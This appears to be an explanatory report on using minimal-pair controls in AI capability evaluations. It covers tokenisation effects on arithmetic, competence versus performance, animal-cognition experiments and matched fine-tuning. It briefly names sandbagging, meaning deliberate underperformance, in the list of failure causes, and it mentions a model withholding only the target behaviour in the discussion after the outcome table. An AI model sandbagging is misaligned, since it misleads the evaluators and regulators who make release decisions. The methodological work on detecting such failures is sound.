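# Minimal-Pair Controls in Capability Evaluations: Telling Inability from a Failure to Elicit

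## Why a failed test does not show inability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers and governments use these evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and a failed test can strongly influence that decision because a model that cannot do a dangerous task needs fewer safeguards. But a model may fail either because it lacks the capability or because the test did not elicit it. A minimal-pair control helps distinguish these explanations. The evaluator pairs the behaviour that the model failed to show (the target behaviour) with another that differs from it in one respect (the matched alternative), and trains and tests both under the same conditions. If the alternative succeeds, explanations that apply equally to both behaviours become less plausible. The method draws on animal learning, comparative cognition, linguistics, machine learning and AI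 safety testing, rather than on a single founding paper.

Arithmetic supplies a well-documented false negative, meaning a failure by a system that had the capability. The language models of 2023 made many mistakes when adding large numbers. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) traced most of these mistakes to how the digits were presented to the model. Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, chunks that the model handles as single symbols. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the software cut numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Grouping from the right gives 8, 302 and 080, which aligns the groups of different numbers by place value. Singh and Strouse had no direct access to the tokens, so they forced the second grouping by writing the numbers with commas. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight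 worked examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations for why the commas helped. The first was that numbers with commas may be more familiar from the training data. They tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash marks instead, and accuracy hardly changed. The second was that extra symbols give a model more steps of computation before it answers. They put separators into the left-to-right positions, which adds tokens without lining up the digits, and the gain disappeared. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found the effect without separators. They fed regrouped tokens directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and its accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training.

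Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, compare this case with an older one from animal research. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved it to a new place out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly at finding the reward. Later work found that the container distracted them, and other tests suggested that they can track hidden objects.

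Tokenisation does not explain every failure at addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sums of up to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. GPT-5, whose tokeniser still groups digits in threes, did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, so tokenisation still affected its accuracy. Yet models that appear to take digits one at a time misaligned the two numbers more often overall. Voudouris and colleagues' conclusion that language models can do arithmetic is well supported for sums of the size that Singh and Strouse used, but it does not follow for sums of a hundred digits.

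### What can make a model fail

Several quite different causes can produce the same wrong answer:

- The model lacks the capability.
- The test makes an auxiliary demand, which is something it requires besides the capability in question. Coping with misaligned digit groups was such a demand. Answer formats are another: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that cannot reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs, but may still give the right completion the higher probability.
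- The prompt is weak, or the evaluator withholds tools or time that the model could have used. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro held up much better on long sums when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short script.
- The evaluator trained the model on the task, but for too short a time or on poor examples.
- The model refuses, or it underperforms deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.
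- The scoring is at fault. The grader that Bie and colleagues used removed commas from answers but not spaces, so it would have marked "1 234" as wrong where the sum was 1234.
- Chance. Bie and colleagues found that many carrying errors look like independent slips. If a model slips with probability *p* at each borderline carry, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a slip rate of 2% and 15 such carries, a model that adds correctly nearly everywhere would still fail about one sum in four.

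Only the first of these explanations is inability. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure supports the absence of a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having it. This is hard to apply in practice because a single score rarely favours one explanation over the others, and several may be true at once.

### Competence and performance

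Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction standard in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the terms to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student's exam performance may not reflect their competence if they cheat, or if they are well prepared but panic.

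Researchers disagree about whether language models have a gap between competence (what they know) and performance (what they do). The linguist Roni Katzir denies that they do. His 2023 paper, *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, discusses sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People often misread these because of the limits of their working memory. Their difficulty varies with noise and sleep, and they often succeed when given more time. For a language model, he argues, "further time and resources are of no use", and a misreading shows that its knowledge is flawed. He gives the example of GPT-3.5, which failed to work out a nested sentence and failed again after he told it to think a bit longer. In his 2026 lecture slides, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*,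 he still classes language models' errors as errors of competence.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that the gap between what a language model knows and how it performs could come from prompting. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so one can check whether it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". One can also ask it in a prompt which sentence is better English, but then the model must also report on its own preferences. Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models and four tasks, and reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as prompting or better. They suggest treating the probabilities as competence and the prompted answers as performance, and conclude that a failure under prompting is not conclusive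 evidence of missing knowledge. Their evidence is limited because they gave no examples in the prompts and could not include chat models, whose probabilities OpenAI did not release.

Millière and Rathkopf add cases in which more computation does help. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses. Given a sentence with a missing word, it ranked the wrong word first after a few repetitions, but ranked the right word first for the same sentence after more. They also cite small networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Such a network can contain a general method for the problem and still answer badly, because memorised answers interfere with the method until later training removes them.

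The evidence on time goes against Katzir. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), moving GPT-5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 98.4% on addition and from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 20.6% to 42.2% on multiplication, so extra time leaves many failures unexplained. Katzir could also reply that a model that writes out its working is a different system from one that answers at once, and that each has exactly the competence it displays. The human side of the comparison is also unsettled. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance even in people.

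An evaluator doesn't have to settle that dispute. Changing the format or the reasoning time turned many failures into successes with no new training, and a safety decision has to account for that. A separate problem with the idea of competence is that "ideal conditions" has no natural limit, so someone determined to credit a model with a capability can always blame the conditions for a failure. To be testable, a claim of inability therefore has to specify its conditions.

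### Three claims that "cannot" may express

The sentence "the model cannot do it" may stand for any of these:

1. The model does not do it when asked.
2. Procedure P cannot bring the model to do it within budget B.
3. No procedure could bring it out.

GPT-3.5's results on addition show how much the three claims differ. Singh and Strouse looked separately at sums whose answer is one digit longer than either of the numbers added. With the default tokens and eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of these right, so the first claim is nearly true of it. Across all the sums in their main test, going from one example to eight of the same kind raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 75.6%, so a claim of the second kind is also reasonable, with direct answers as the procedure and eight examples as the budget. The third claim is false, because when the examples in the prompt led the model to copy the problem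 out with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as on problems that already had commas.

Testing can establish the first claim and can support the second, bounded inability, which means failure under a named procedure and budget. Testing cannot establish the third, which also covers procedures that nobody has tried or invented. Even mathematical proofs of limits tend to apply only to a particular procedure. Millière and Rathkopf cite a theoretical result that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. The limit loosens when the model can write down intermediate steps.

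Published papers often draw broader conclusions than their tests support. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched the literature for evaluations of language models and found 18,574 papers. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that changed GPT-5's multiplication score by more than 80 percentage points. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation (the prompting, tools, training or other work used to bring out the capability) is a claim about one test configuration. Bie and colleagues argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on the wording of a prompt whose intent is clear. That is a sensible standard for a product, but a failure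 with one wording still shows only that the model failed under that test configuration.

Evaluators often use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task. This can overcome a reluctance to answer or a misunderstanding of the format, but it can also teach the model something new, and success after fine-tuning does not by itself show which happened. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of tool-using sequence models, Mamba and LSTM networks trained on step-by-step demonstrations with five-digit numbers went on to add thousand-digit numbers perfectly. The result shows that these networks can learn long addition from short examples, which is different from showing that a given model already has the skill. An evaluator has to decide which of the two the test is meant to measure. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, what it can learn with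 little training may matter as much as what it can already do.

### From the positive control to the minimal pair

A model that still fails after being fine-tuned on the target behaviour may have been trained too briefly, or a software fault may have scrambled the examples. Laboratories address this kind of doubt with a positive control, a case in which the procedure should succeed. For example, a chemist who finds no lead in a water sample runs the same test on water with lead added. If the test detects no lead there either, the first result is little evidence that the sample is lead-free.

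The same check works for a model. The evaluator applies the whole procedure, including its prompts, training and grader, to a control task that the model is known to be able to do. A success shows that the procedure can work, and it shows more the closer the control is to the target task. For example, if a model learns to answer in capital letters, the training software works, but the target may still have needed longer training, a different answer format or a more careful grader.

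A minimal-pair control is a positive control that is as similar to the target behaviour as the evaluator can make it. The two behaviours share the same model, instructions, answer format, amount of training and scoring, and differ only in the respect that is supposed to matter. Each behaviour can succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Target behaviour | Matched alternative | What the result supports |
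|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Inability, under this procedure and budget. Causes that would have struck both behaviours equally lose force. |
| Fails | Fails | No conclusion about the target. The procedure may be at fault. |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model has the capability or has just learned it. An earlier failure was a failure to elicit. |
| Succeeds | Fails | The capability is shown. The pair was badly chosen, since the alternative was the harder of the two or made a demand of its own. |

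The inference in the first row assumes that a procedure that works for the alternative would also work for the target if the model were capable of it. If the alternative is easier, or if the model is withholding only the target behaviour, the same pattern appears without any inability. The pattern in the second row can come from either a broken procedure or a model that lacks both behaviours, so the evaluator has to repair the procedure, or find an alternative the model can produce, before failure on the target can count as evidence.

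The addition tests contain a pair of this kind, although Singh and Strouse did not present it as one. The target behaviour is sums whose answer is longer than either number added, and the matched alternative is sums whose answer is as long as one of them. GPT-3.5 received both with the default tokens, eight examples and the same grader. It got 844 of 900 right where the lengths matched and 33 of 400 where the answer was longer. Refusal, a misunderstood instruction or a scoring fault would have lowered both figures, and the gap is too large to be chance. But a longer answer also requires a carry into a new leading digit, so the pair differs in two respects, and the carry might have been the obstacle. The runs with commas are evidence against this, because they included the same kinds of sum, with the same final carry, and GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of 1,300. The remaining explanation is that,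 with the default tokens, the digit groups in a longer answer do not line up with those in the question. The pair therefore supports only a narrow claim of inability, that GPT-3.5 could not add across misaligned groups when it had to answer directly after eight examples.

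## Choosing an alternative that differs only in the capability in question

Separating the two differences in the addition pair took extra runs. An evaluator who designs a pair in advance can find many unwanted differences before running any test.

### Building the pair

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the inability claim, naming the model, the behaviour, the elicitation procedure and the budget.
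2. List everything that the target task requires of the model, including requirements that seem trivial.
3. Change the one requirement that the claim names, and keep the others.
4. Go through the list again for the new task, because changing one requirement often changes another.

Suppose someone claims that a vision-language model cannot tell whether one shape is inside another when it has to answer directly. In the target task, the model sees a small square and a large ring and must say whether the square is inside the ring. In the alternative, it sees the same pictures and must say whether the square is above the ring.

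| What the task requires | Target behaviour | Matched alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Making out a square and a ring | Same pictures | Same pictures |
| Understanding a yes-or-no question | Same wording | Same wording, except for one word |
| Judging a relation | Inside | Above |
| Answering in the right format | "Yes" or "no" | "Yes" or "no" |
| Doing better than a guess | "Yes" is right for a third of the pictures | "Yes" is right for a third of the pictures |

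The fourth step reveals a problem here. Whenever "yes" is the right answer to the target question, the ring surrounds the square, which may make the square harder to see. A model that has trouble seeing the square could fail the target and pass the alternative even though it understands "inside". The evaluator can check for this by varying the square's colour and asking the model to name the colour.

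The choice of alternative also limits how broad the claim can be. "Above" would be a poor alternative for testing the claim that the model cannot judge spatial relations, because it is a spatial relation too and success on it would refute the claim. To test that claim, the evaluator needs several spatial relations as targets and a non-spatial alternative, such as whether the two shapes have the same colour.

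The list in the second step is limited by the rival explanations the evaluator can think of. Researchers who study animals and infants have long experience in finding such explanations. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) draw five principles from animal research. Experimenters should design controls as an opponent of their own conclusion would, vary the materials, study how a subject fails as well as how often, keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it, and "meet the organism where it is", which means not putting the subject at a disadvantage unrelated to the question. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 lecture, gives six principles that largely overlap with these. Mitchell also warns against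 projecting human traits onto machines and asks researchers to value negative results.

Both works use the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer with how he did when the questioner did not. A horse that could calculate would have done equally well in both cases. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and Pfungst concluded that the horse was reading small changes in people's faces.

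### Kinds of pair

A pair can keep the content the same and change the relation, for example from "inside" to "above". Such pairs suit a claim about one concept, and the chimpanzee experiments below use them.

A pair can also keep the rule and change the material. Mitchell describes letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models the same puzzles with an invented alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols had replaced the letters. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did substantially worse. A model that succeeds with the ordinary alphabet understands the puzzle format. However, it may fail with the invented one because it can't look up the unfamiliar order, not because it can't make the analogy. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by also asking which letter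 comes next in the new alphabet.

The last kind of alternative requires the same knowledge but a different way of answering. Hu and Levy's comparison of prompted answers with sentence probabilities is one example. In an older example, the psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and argued that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers concluded that young infants do understand this, but may forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements of a search. Success on the alternative in such a pair is evidence that the subject has the knowledge, so failure on the target task supports only the narrower claim that the subject cannot express that knowledge in the way the task requires.

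### A pair that differs in two respects

In a 2007 study that Mitchell recounts, infants watched a puppet show with wooden shapes. A circle tried and failed to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it to the top, and in the other a square pushed it to the bottom. Infants nearly always reached for the helpful triangle afterwards, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. But the circle also bounced up and down at the top in the helping episode and did not bounce in the hindering one, so the infants might simply have liked the bouncing.

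In 2012 a team led by D. Scarf fixed the pair by varying the bouncing independently of the helping and hindering. In one condition the circle bounced only after being helped, in another only after being hindered, and in a third in both episodes. The infants tended to choose the character from the episode with bouncing, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both. An evaluator can fix a pair for a language model the same way, by identifying which two things changed together and then running the combinations in which only one of them changes.

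Removing one unwanted difference can introduce another. J. K. Hamlin, first author on the 2007 study, replied in 2015 that small changes in Scarf's puppet show may have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 a third group repeated the original experiment across 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper, so the effect is now in doubt. Rane and colleagues describe a similar sequence in research on whether macaques can perceive number. The monkeys might have been judging the total dark area of the dots in a picture, so the experimenters held that area constant. But pictures with more dots then had smaller dots, which gave the monkeys another way to succeed without perceiving number. The experimenters eventually used seven sets of pictures, each blocking a different shortcut.

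### Chimpanzees and the rival's point of view

Researchers have disputed since 1978 whether chimpanzees understand what others see and believe. Early experiments suggested that they do not: young chimpanzees, for instance, begged for food from a person whose head was covered by a bucket. Most of these tests required an animal to cooperate with a human. Around 2000, researchers instead made chimpanzees compete with each other for food, and the animals took account of what a rival could see. The change in elicitation turned a failure into a success, but it did not show how far their understanding went.

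Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, used competition to compare two abilities. One is telling whether a rival knows where the food is, and the other is telling whether a rival falsely believes it is somewhere else.

Their first experiment tested knowledge. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a table with three cups, and the experimenter hid a piece of food under each of two cups. The subject saw both pieces being hidden, and could see that the rival had watched only one. In the main condition the rival chose first, out of the subject's sight. The rival would probably take the piece it knew about, so the subject should pick the other one. When the subject chose first, what the rival had seen did not matter.

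Ten chimpanzees had 12 trials in each of these conditions. They picked the piece the rival had not seen in an average of 59% of trials when they chose second and 50% when they chose first, calculated from the counts for each animal and excluding choices of the empty cup. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but not large. Twelve six-year-old children did the same task with toys and averaged 76% and 40%, respectively.

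Kaminski and colleagues tested several other explanations of this result:

- The subject might avoid any food that a rival has looked at, which they call the "evil eye" hypothesis. It predicts that the subject will avoid the food whoever chooses first, and the chimpanzees did not.
- The subject might be reading the rival's behaviour at the moment of choice. When the subject chose first and could watch the rival, it still picked at random between the two pieces.
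- The animals might have picked up some accidental cue to where the food was. Rivals who had seen nothing go in found the food no more often than chance.
- The animals might not have been following the game. When they could see everything, including the rival's choice, they did well.

The second experiment tested both kinds of understanding in one game. Eight chimpanzees took part, six of them from the first experiment. The subject and the rival both saw a piece of banana go under one of the three cups. The experimenter then lifted the banana and either put it back or moved it to another cup, and the rival either saw this or did not. The rival always chose first, again out of sight. The subject could then try for the banana or take a piece of apple from a separate cup that the rival could not reach.

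If the banana had moved while the rival could not see, the rival would look in the old place and miss it. If the banana had only been lifted and put back under the same cup, the rival would probably have taken it. The target behaviour, which a chimpanzee that understood false belief should show, is therefore trying for the banana more often after an unseen move than after an unseen lift. The matched alternative is trying for the banana more often when the rival had not seen the last step than when it had.

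The chimpanzees succeeded at the alternative (p = 0.006), but whether the banana had moved made no significant difference to their choices. Twenty six-year-olds succeeded at both. Kaminski and colleagues had hoped that three-year-olds would show the chimpanzees' pattern, but the twenty they tested paid no attention to what the rival had seen and mostly took the safe option. Because they failed at the alternative as well, we can't tell from their result whether they understand false belief.

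The design is good because the cups, the rival, the food and the order of events were the same for both behaviours, so the chimpanzees' failure was not due to a general inability to cope with the game. But the sample was small. Even in the six-year-olds, who did understand, the direct comparison between an unseen move and an unseen lift only just reached significance with twenty children (p = 0.027). By a rough calculation, if the effect in chimpanzees were as large relative to its spread, a test with eight of them would detect it about one time in four. It is also not entirely clear what success on the alternative means. After an unseen lift, the rival's information was still correct, so trying for the banana was a poor choice. The chimpanzees seem to have treated any rival who missed the last step as ignorant.

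Kaminski and colleagues left three explanations of the failure open. Chimpanzees may lack the concept of belief. They may need years of language to develop it, as children perhaps do. Or they may have the concept but be unable to set aside their own knowledge of where the food is, since chimpanzees are worse than young children at holding back a response. In that case, the failure would come from an auxiliary demand.

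### Looking instead of choosing

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reduced this demand in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) by tracking the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films. In one film, a man watches someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While he is away, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves altogether. When the man returned, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. In a second film, about a hidden object, 17 of 22 did the equivalent. The first result alone could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but the second could not (p = 0.02). The apes did not have to choose anything, and because the figure or object had gone, its real location could not attract their gaze.

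The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 2017 that colours and movements in the films might have guided the apes' gaze without any understanding of belief. Krupenye's team then replaced the human actor with a moving shape and did not find the same pattern of looking. The apes may also have learned from experience that people search where they last saw a thing. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this possibility in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019). Apes first handled a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some apes it was solid, and for others it was see-through up close. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an object disappeared while an actor was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had handled the solid barrier looked where the actor would mistakenly search. A rule about the actor's visible behaviour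 cannot explain this difference, because both groups saw the same behaviour.

These results make it less likely that apes have no grasp of false belief at all. They are not conclusive, because largely the same team produced both studies, and the second extends the first rather than independently replicating it. Kulke and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, also could not reproduce most of the effects they tried to replicate using looking tests of this kind in humans. And an ape that looks in the right place may still be unable to use the same information when it chooses food. Kaminski and colleagues' result therefore still supports the claim that these chimpanzees did not exploit a rival's false belief in this game, but not the general claim in their title that chimpanzees do not know what others believe.

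### Demands that weigh more on the target

A high success rate on the matched alternative limits how much failure on the target can be explained by auxiliary demands the two tasks share. Suppose a model copes with these demands with probability *d* and, when it does, performs the alternative with probability *a*. Its success rate on the alternative is then *d* × *a*. If that rate is 95%, *d* must be at least 95%, because *a* cannot be more than 1. If the same *d* applies to the target, the auxiliary demands can explain at most a 5% failure rate there, so a model that fails nearly every time must be failing for another reason.

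This works only if *d* is the same for both. To predict an ignorant rival, a chimpanzee only has to expect that the rival may not find the food, but to predict a mistaken one, it has to expect the rival to go where the chimpanzee knows there is no food, which takes more restraint. Success on the alternative does not limit how much this extra demand could lower performance. The argument is also weaker when success on the alternative is modest, as in the first chimpanzee experiment, because a low success rate is compatible with a low *d*.

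If a demand may affect performance on the target more than on the alternative, the evaluator can reduce that demand and see whether performance on the target recovers, as the eye-tracking studies did. The evaluator can also add the demand to the alternative and see whether performance there fails as well.

Task demands can also affect some models more than others. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using two contrasts. The first compared having the model write out the answer with checking whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The problems were number patterns and trick questions. One trick question asks for the price of the cheaper of two items that cost $13 together, when one costs $10 more than the other. The tempting answer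 is $3, and the right answer is $1.50. The second contrast compared asking the model a question about language with reading the model's probabilities directly, on the tasks of predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This interaction between size and method was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. The Pythia models mostly did not show this pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training and found that its ability in number patterns and word prediction showed up earlier with the less demanding method.

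The models dated from 2023 and early 2024 and had no fine-tuning, and Hu and Frank tried only one prompt for each question about language, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. But a small model may fail to meet a demand that a large one meets easily, so an evaluator who reuses a pair has to check the alternative again on each new model. Hu and Frank separate such demands from the difficulty of the capability itself. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand. Evaluators need to check separately whether the two behaviours differ in difficulty.

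### Grammatical minimal pairs

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, and language-model researchers have used such pairs for about ten years. One example is "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model that gives the correct sentence the higher probability in many pairs like this has learned that verbs agree with their subjects. BLiMP, a collection from 2020, has about 67,000 English pairs. A grammatical minimal pair becomes part of a minimal-pair control when an evaluator compares a rule that the model fails with a similar rule that it passes, using the same vocabulary and scoring. The pair is not a control by itself because its two sentences make up one test of one behaviour.

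*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why the pairing matters. A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would want to say what it means. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that someone wants to express message *m*, let *ε* be the small probability of a grammatical slip, and let *K* be the number of slips that could happen at that point. The correct sentence then has a probability of roughly *P*(*m*), and a version with one particular slip has roughly *P*(*m*) × *ε*/*K*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *P*(*m*) and leaves *K*/*ε*, which depends only on how likely that slip is.

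If two sentences convey different messages, the probabilities of those messages also affect the comparison. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but sentences about an unnamed man are far more common than sentences about someone called Cordelia, so a model that has learned the rule might still assign the second a higher probability. The evaluator could instead compare "He went to the store himself" with "He went to the store herself". Because "himself" and "herself" may not be equally common, the evaluator should also compare "She went to the store herself" with "She went to the store himself".

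The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues have criticised the whole method. They argue that people can judge a sentence without a second one beside it, and that if probability reflected grammar, some level of probability would separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts no such level, since messages vary so much. In their tests, the models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When they pooled all the sentences, no way of using the probabilities separated good from bad well, and the best result was no higher than 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reply justifies using pairs, but it also means that a badly matched pair can make a model look less able than it is.

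Matching pairs takes human work. For *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian collection, annotators read each pair, compared it with the rule it was meant to test, and rejected it if it changed several features at once. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) covered so many languages that only spot checks were feasible in some of them. An evaluator with a few hundred pairs can have each one checked as in *RuBLiMP*, preferably by someone who did not write the pairs.

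### Where forced choices mislead

Even a well-matched pair may not predict what a model does when it writes freely. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* with programs that translate English into German. They deliberately tested faults that such programs hardly ever commit, such as replacing a noun with the vague word *Ding* ("thing"). They replaced a random noun in each human translation with *Ding* and checked which version the program gave a higher probability. Their smaller programs, which they had trained to imitate larger ones, gave the faulty version a higher probability in 5.3% of cases. The figure was 8.8% for another implausible fault, a wrong grammatical case after certain prepositions. Someone who saw only these numbers would wrongly conclude that the programs make both mistakes regularly.

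The cause was the human wording. In one example the program gave its own translation a score of −0.09 (closer to zero means more probable). A correct human translation with less usual words scored −3.61, and the same translation with *Ding* in it scored −2.34. Both versions of the human translation were so far from anything the program would write that the difference between their scores meant little. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the two figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. Errors that such programs do make, such as leaving out a clause, still showed up. They recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a model will write, and human-written ones for testing how it handles unusual text.

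Hu and Frank found that models showed some abilities when choosing between given answers but not when writing freely. Here, choosing between given sentences suggested faults that did not appear in free writing, so neither method is always fairer. If the claim is about what a model will write, the evaluator should test both behaviours in free writing and use forced choices as additional evidence about what the model knows.

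### When the alternative succeeds for another reason

More recent work on abstract reasoning shows that evaluators also need to examine successes. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text with numbers for the colours, and had to give the rule as well as the finished grid.

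With text, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it could run code. With images, it solved 29.2%, while people solved 73%. The text and image versions use the same rules, but part of the models' failure on images came from seeing the grid or drawing the answer, not from the reasoning. With images, o3 stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended for 40.0% of the puzzles, more than it solved, which counts against concluding that it could not reason abstractly about images. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. All three models also had trouble working out a grid's size from an image, which the text version does not require.

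Even with text, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without using the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. Some of these rules relied on the colour numbers. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, although the numbers were arbitrary labels. Images don't contain these numbers, so such a rule can't be found in them. The text and image versions therefore differed both in how the model saw the puzzle and in which shortcuts were available.

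This evidence is limited because Beger and colleagues had no rules from people who got a puzzle wrong, and could not classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. A model may also not have used the rule it stated to solve the puzzle, although the rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. For an evaluator, the remedy is to ask the model for its method on both the target and the matched alternative, and to remove any shortcut that only the alternative offers. In these puzzles, an evaluator could assign the colour numbers at random for each puzzle and check whether the model still succeeds with text.

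## Giving both behaviours the same chance to be learned

Even a well-chosen pair will mislead if the model has a better chance to learn one behaviour than the other. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a vision-language model to judge "inside" and to judge "above", and the model learns only "above". If the training was not equally good for both, this result is not evidence that the model cannot learn "inside".

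### What has to be equal

The simplest arrangement is to train two copies of the same model, one on each behaviour. An evaluator can instead train a single model on a mix of both sets of examples. This guarantees the same number of steps and the same settings, but learning one behaviour may interfere with learning the other.

The optimiser, training loss, hyperparameters and random seed can each favour one behaviour over the other. The optimiser is the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights during training to reduce the training loss, which is the model's error on the examples. Hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

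| What to match | How a mismatch can look like inability | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | The target has fewer distinct examples, although the files are the same size | Remove near-duplicates, then count |
| Length and format | The software cuts off the longer target examples | Use one template and check the length limit |
| Clarity of the cue | The examples leave it unclear when the target behaviour is wanted | Tie each behaviour to an explicit cue |
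| Prior exposure | The model met the alternative, but not the target, in its original training | Use invented material, and test both behaviours before training |
| Starting model | The two copies differ in version or numerical precision | Start both from the same saved file |
| Optimiser and hyperparameters | The settings suit only the alternative | Search equally hard for both |
| Training steps | Training stops before the model has learned the target | Plot learning curves and extend the target's budget |
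| Random seeds | The target had one unlucky run | Run each behaviour several times |
| Early rewards (reinforcement learning only) | The model never produces the target, so there is nothing to reward | Measure both success rates before training |

Training sets of almost the same size can differ in what they cover. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, fine-tuned a small model to revise a list of planned actions when circumstances change. An action should go ahead if one of its justifications fails but another survives. After training on about 12,700 examples without such cases, the model wrongly withdrew the action in 26 of 34 tests. Three other copies, trained on about 12,300 examples that included such cases, made this mistake at most once each. Someone who had seen only the first model might have concluded that it could not learn the distinction. They could not have spotted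 the problem from its final training loss, which was far lower than that of the other copies (about 0.000015, compared with 0.0008).

This is still a loose match, as Abouzahra points out. The richer training set also added other kinds of cases, and each version had only one run. Abouzahra compared the fine-tuned copies with models that had no training on the task, but those models ran at lower numerical precision, which may explain part of the difference.

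Prior exposure is harder to match because few developers publish their training data. Training new models from scratch solves this problem, but the result applies to those models and not to the one under evaluation. For an existing model, the evaluator can use material the model can't have seen, such as facts about invented people. Researchers have used such facts to study why models can recall some facts in only one direction. The evaluator also needs to test both behaviours before training. If the model already gets 40% of the alternative right and none of the target, training on equal numbers of examples won't remove the head start.

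### A clear cue and enough runs

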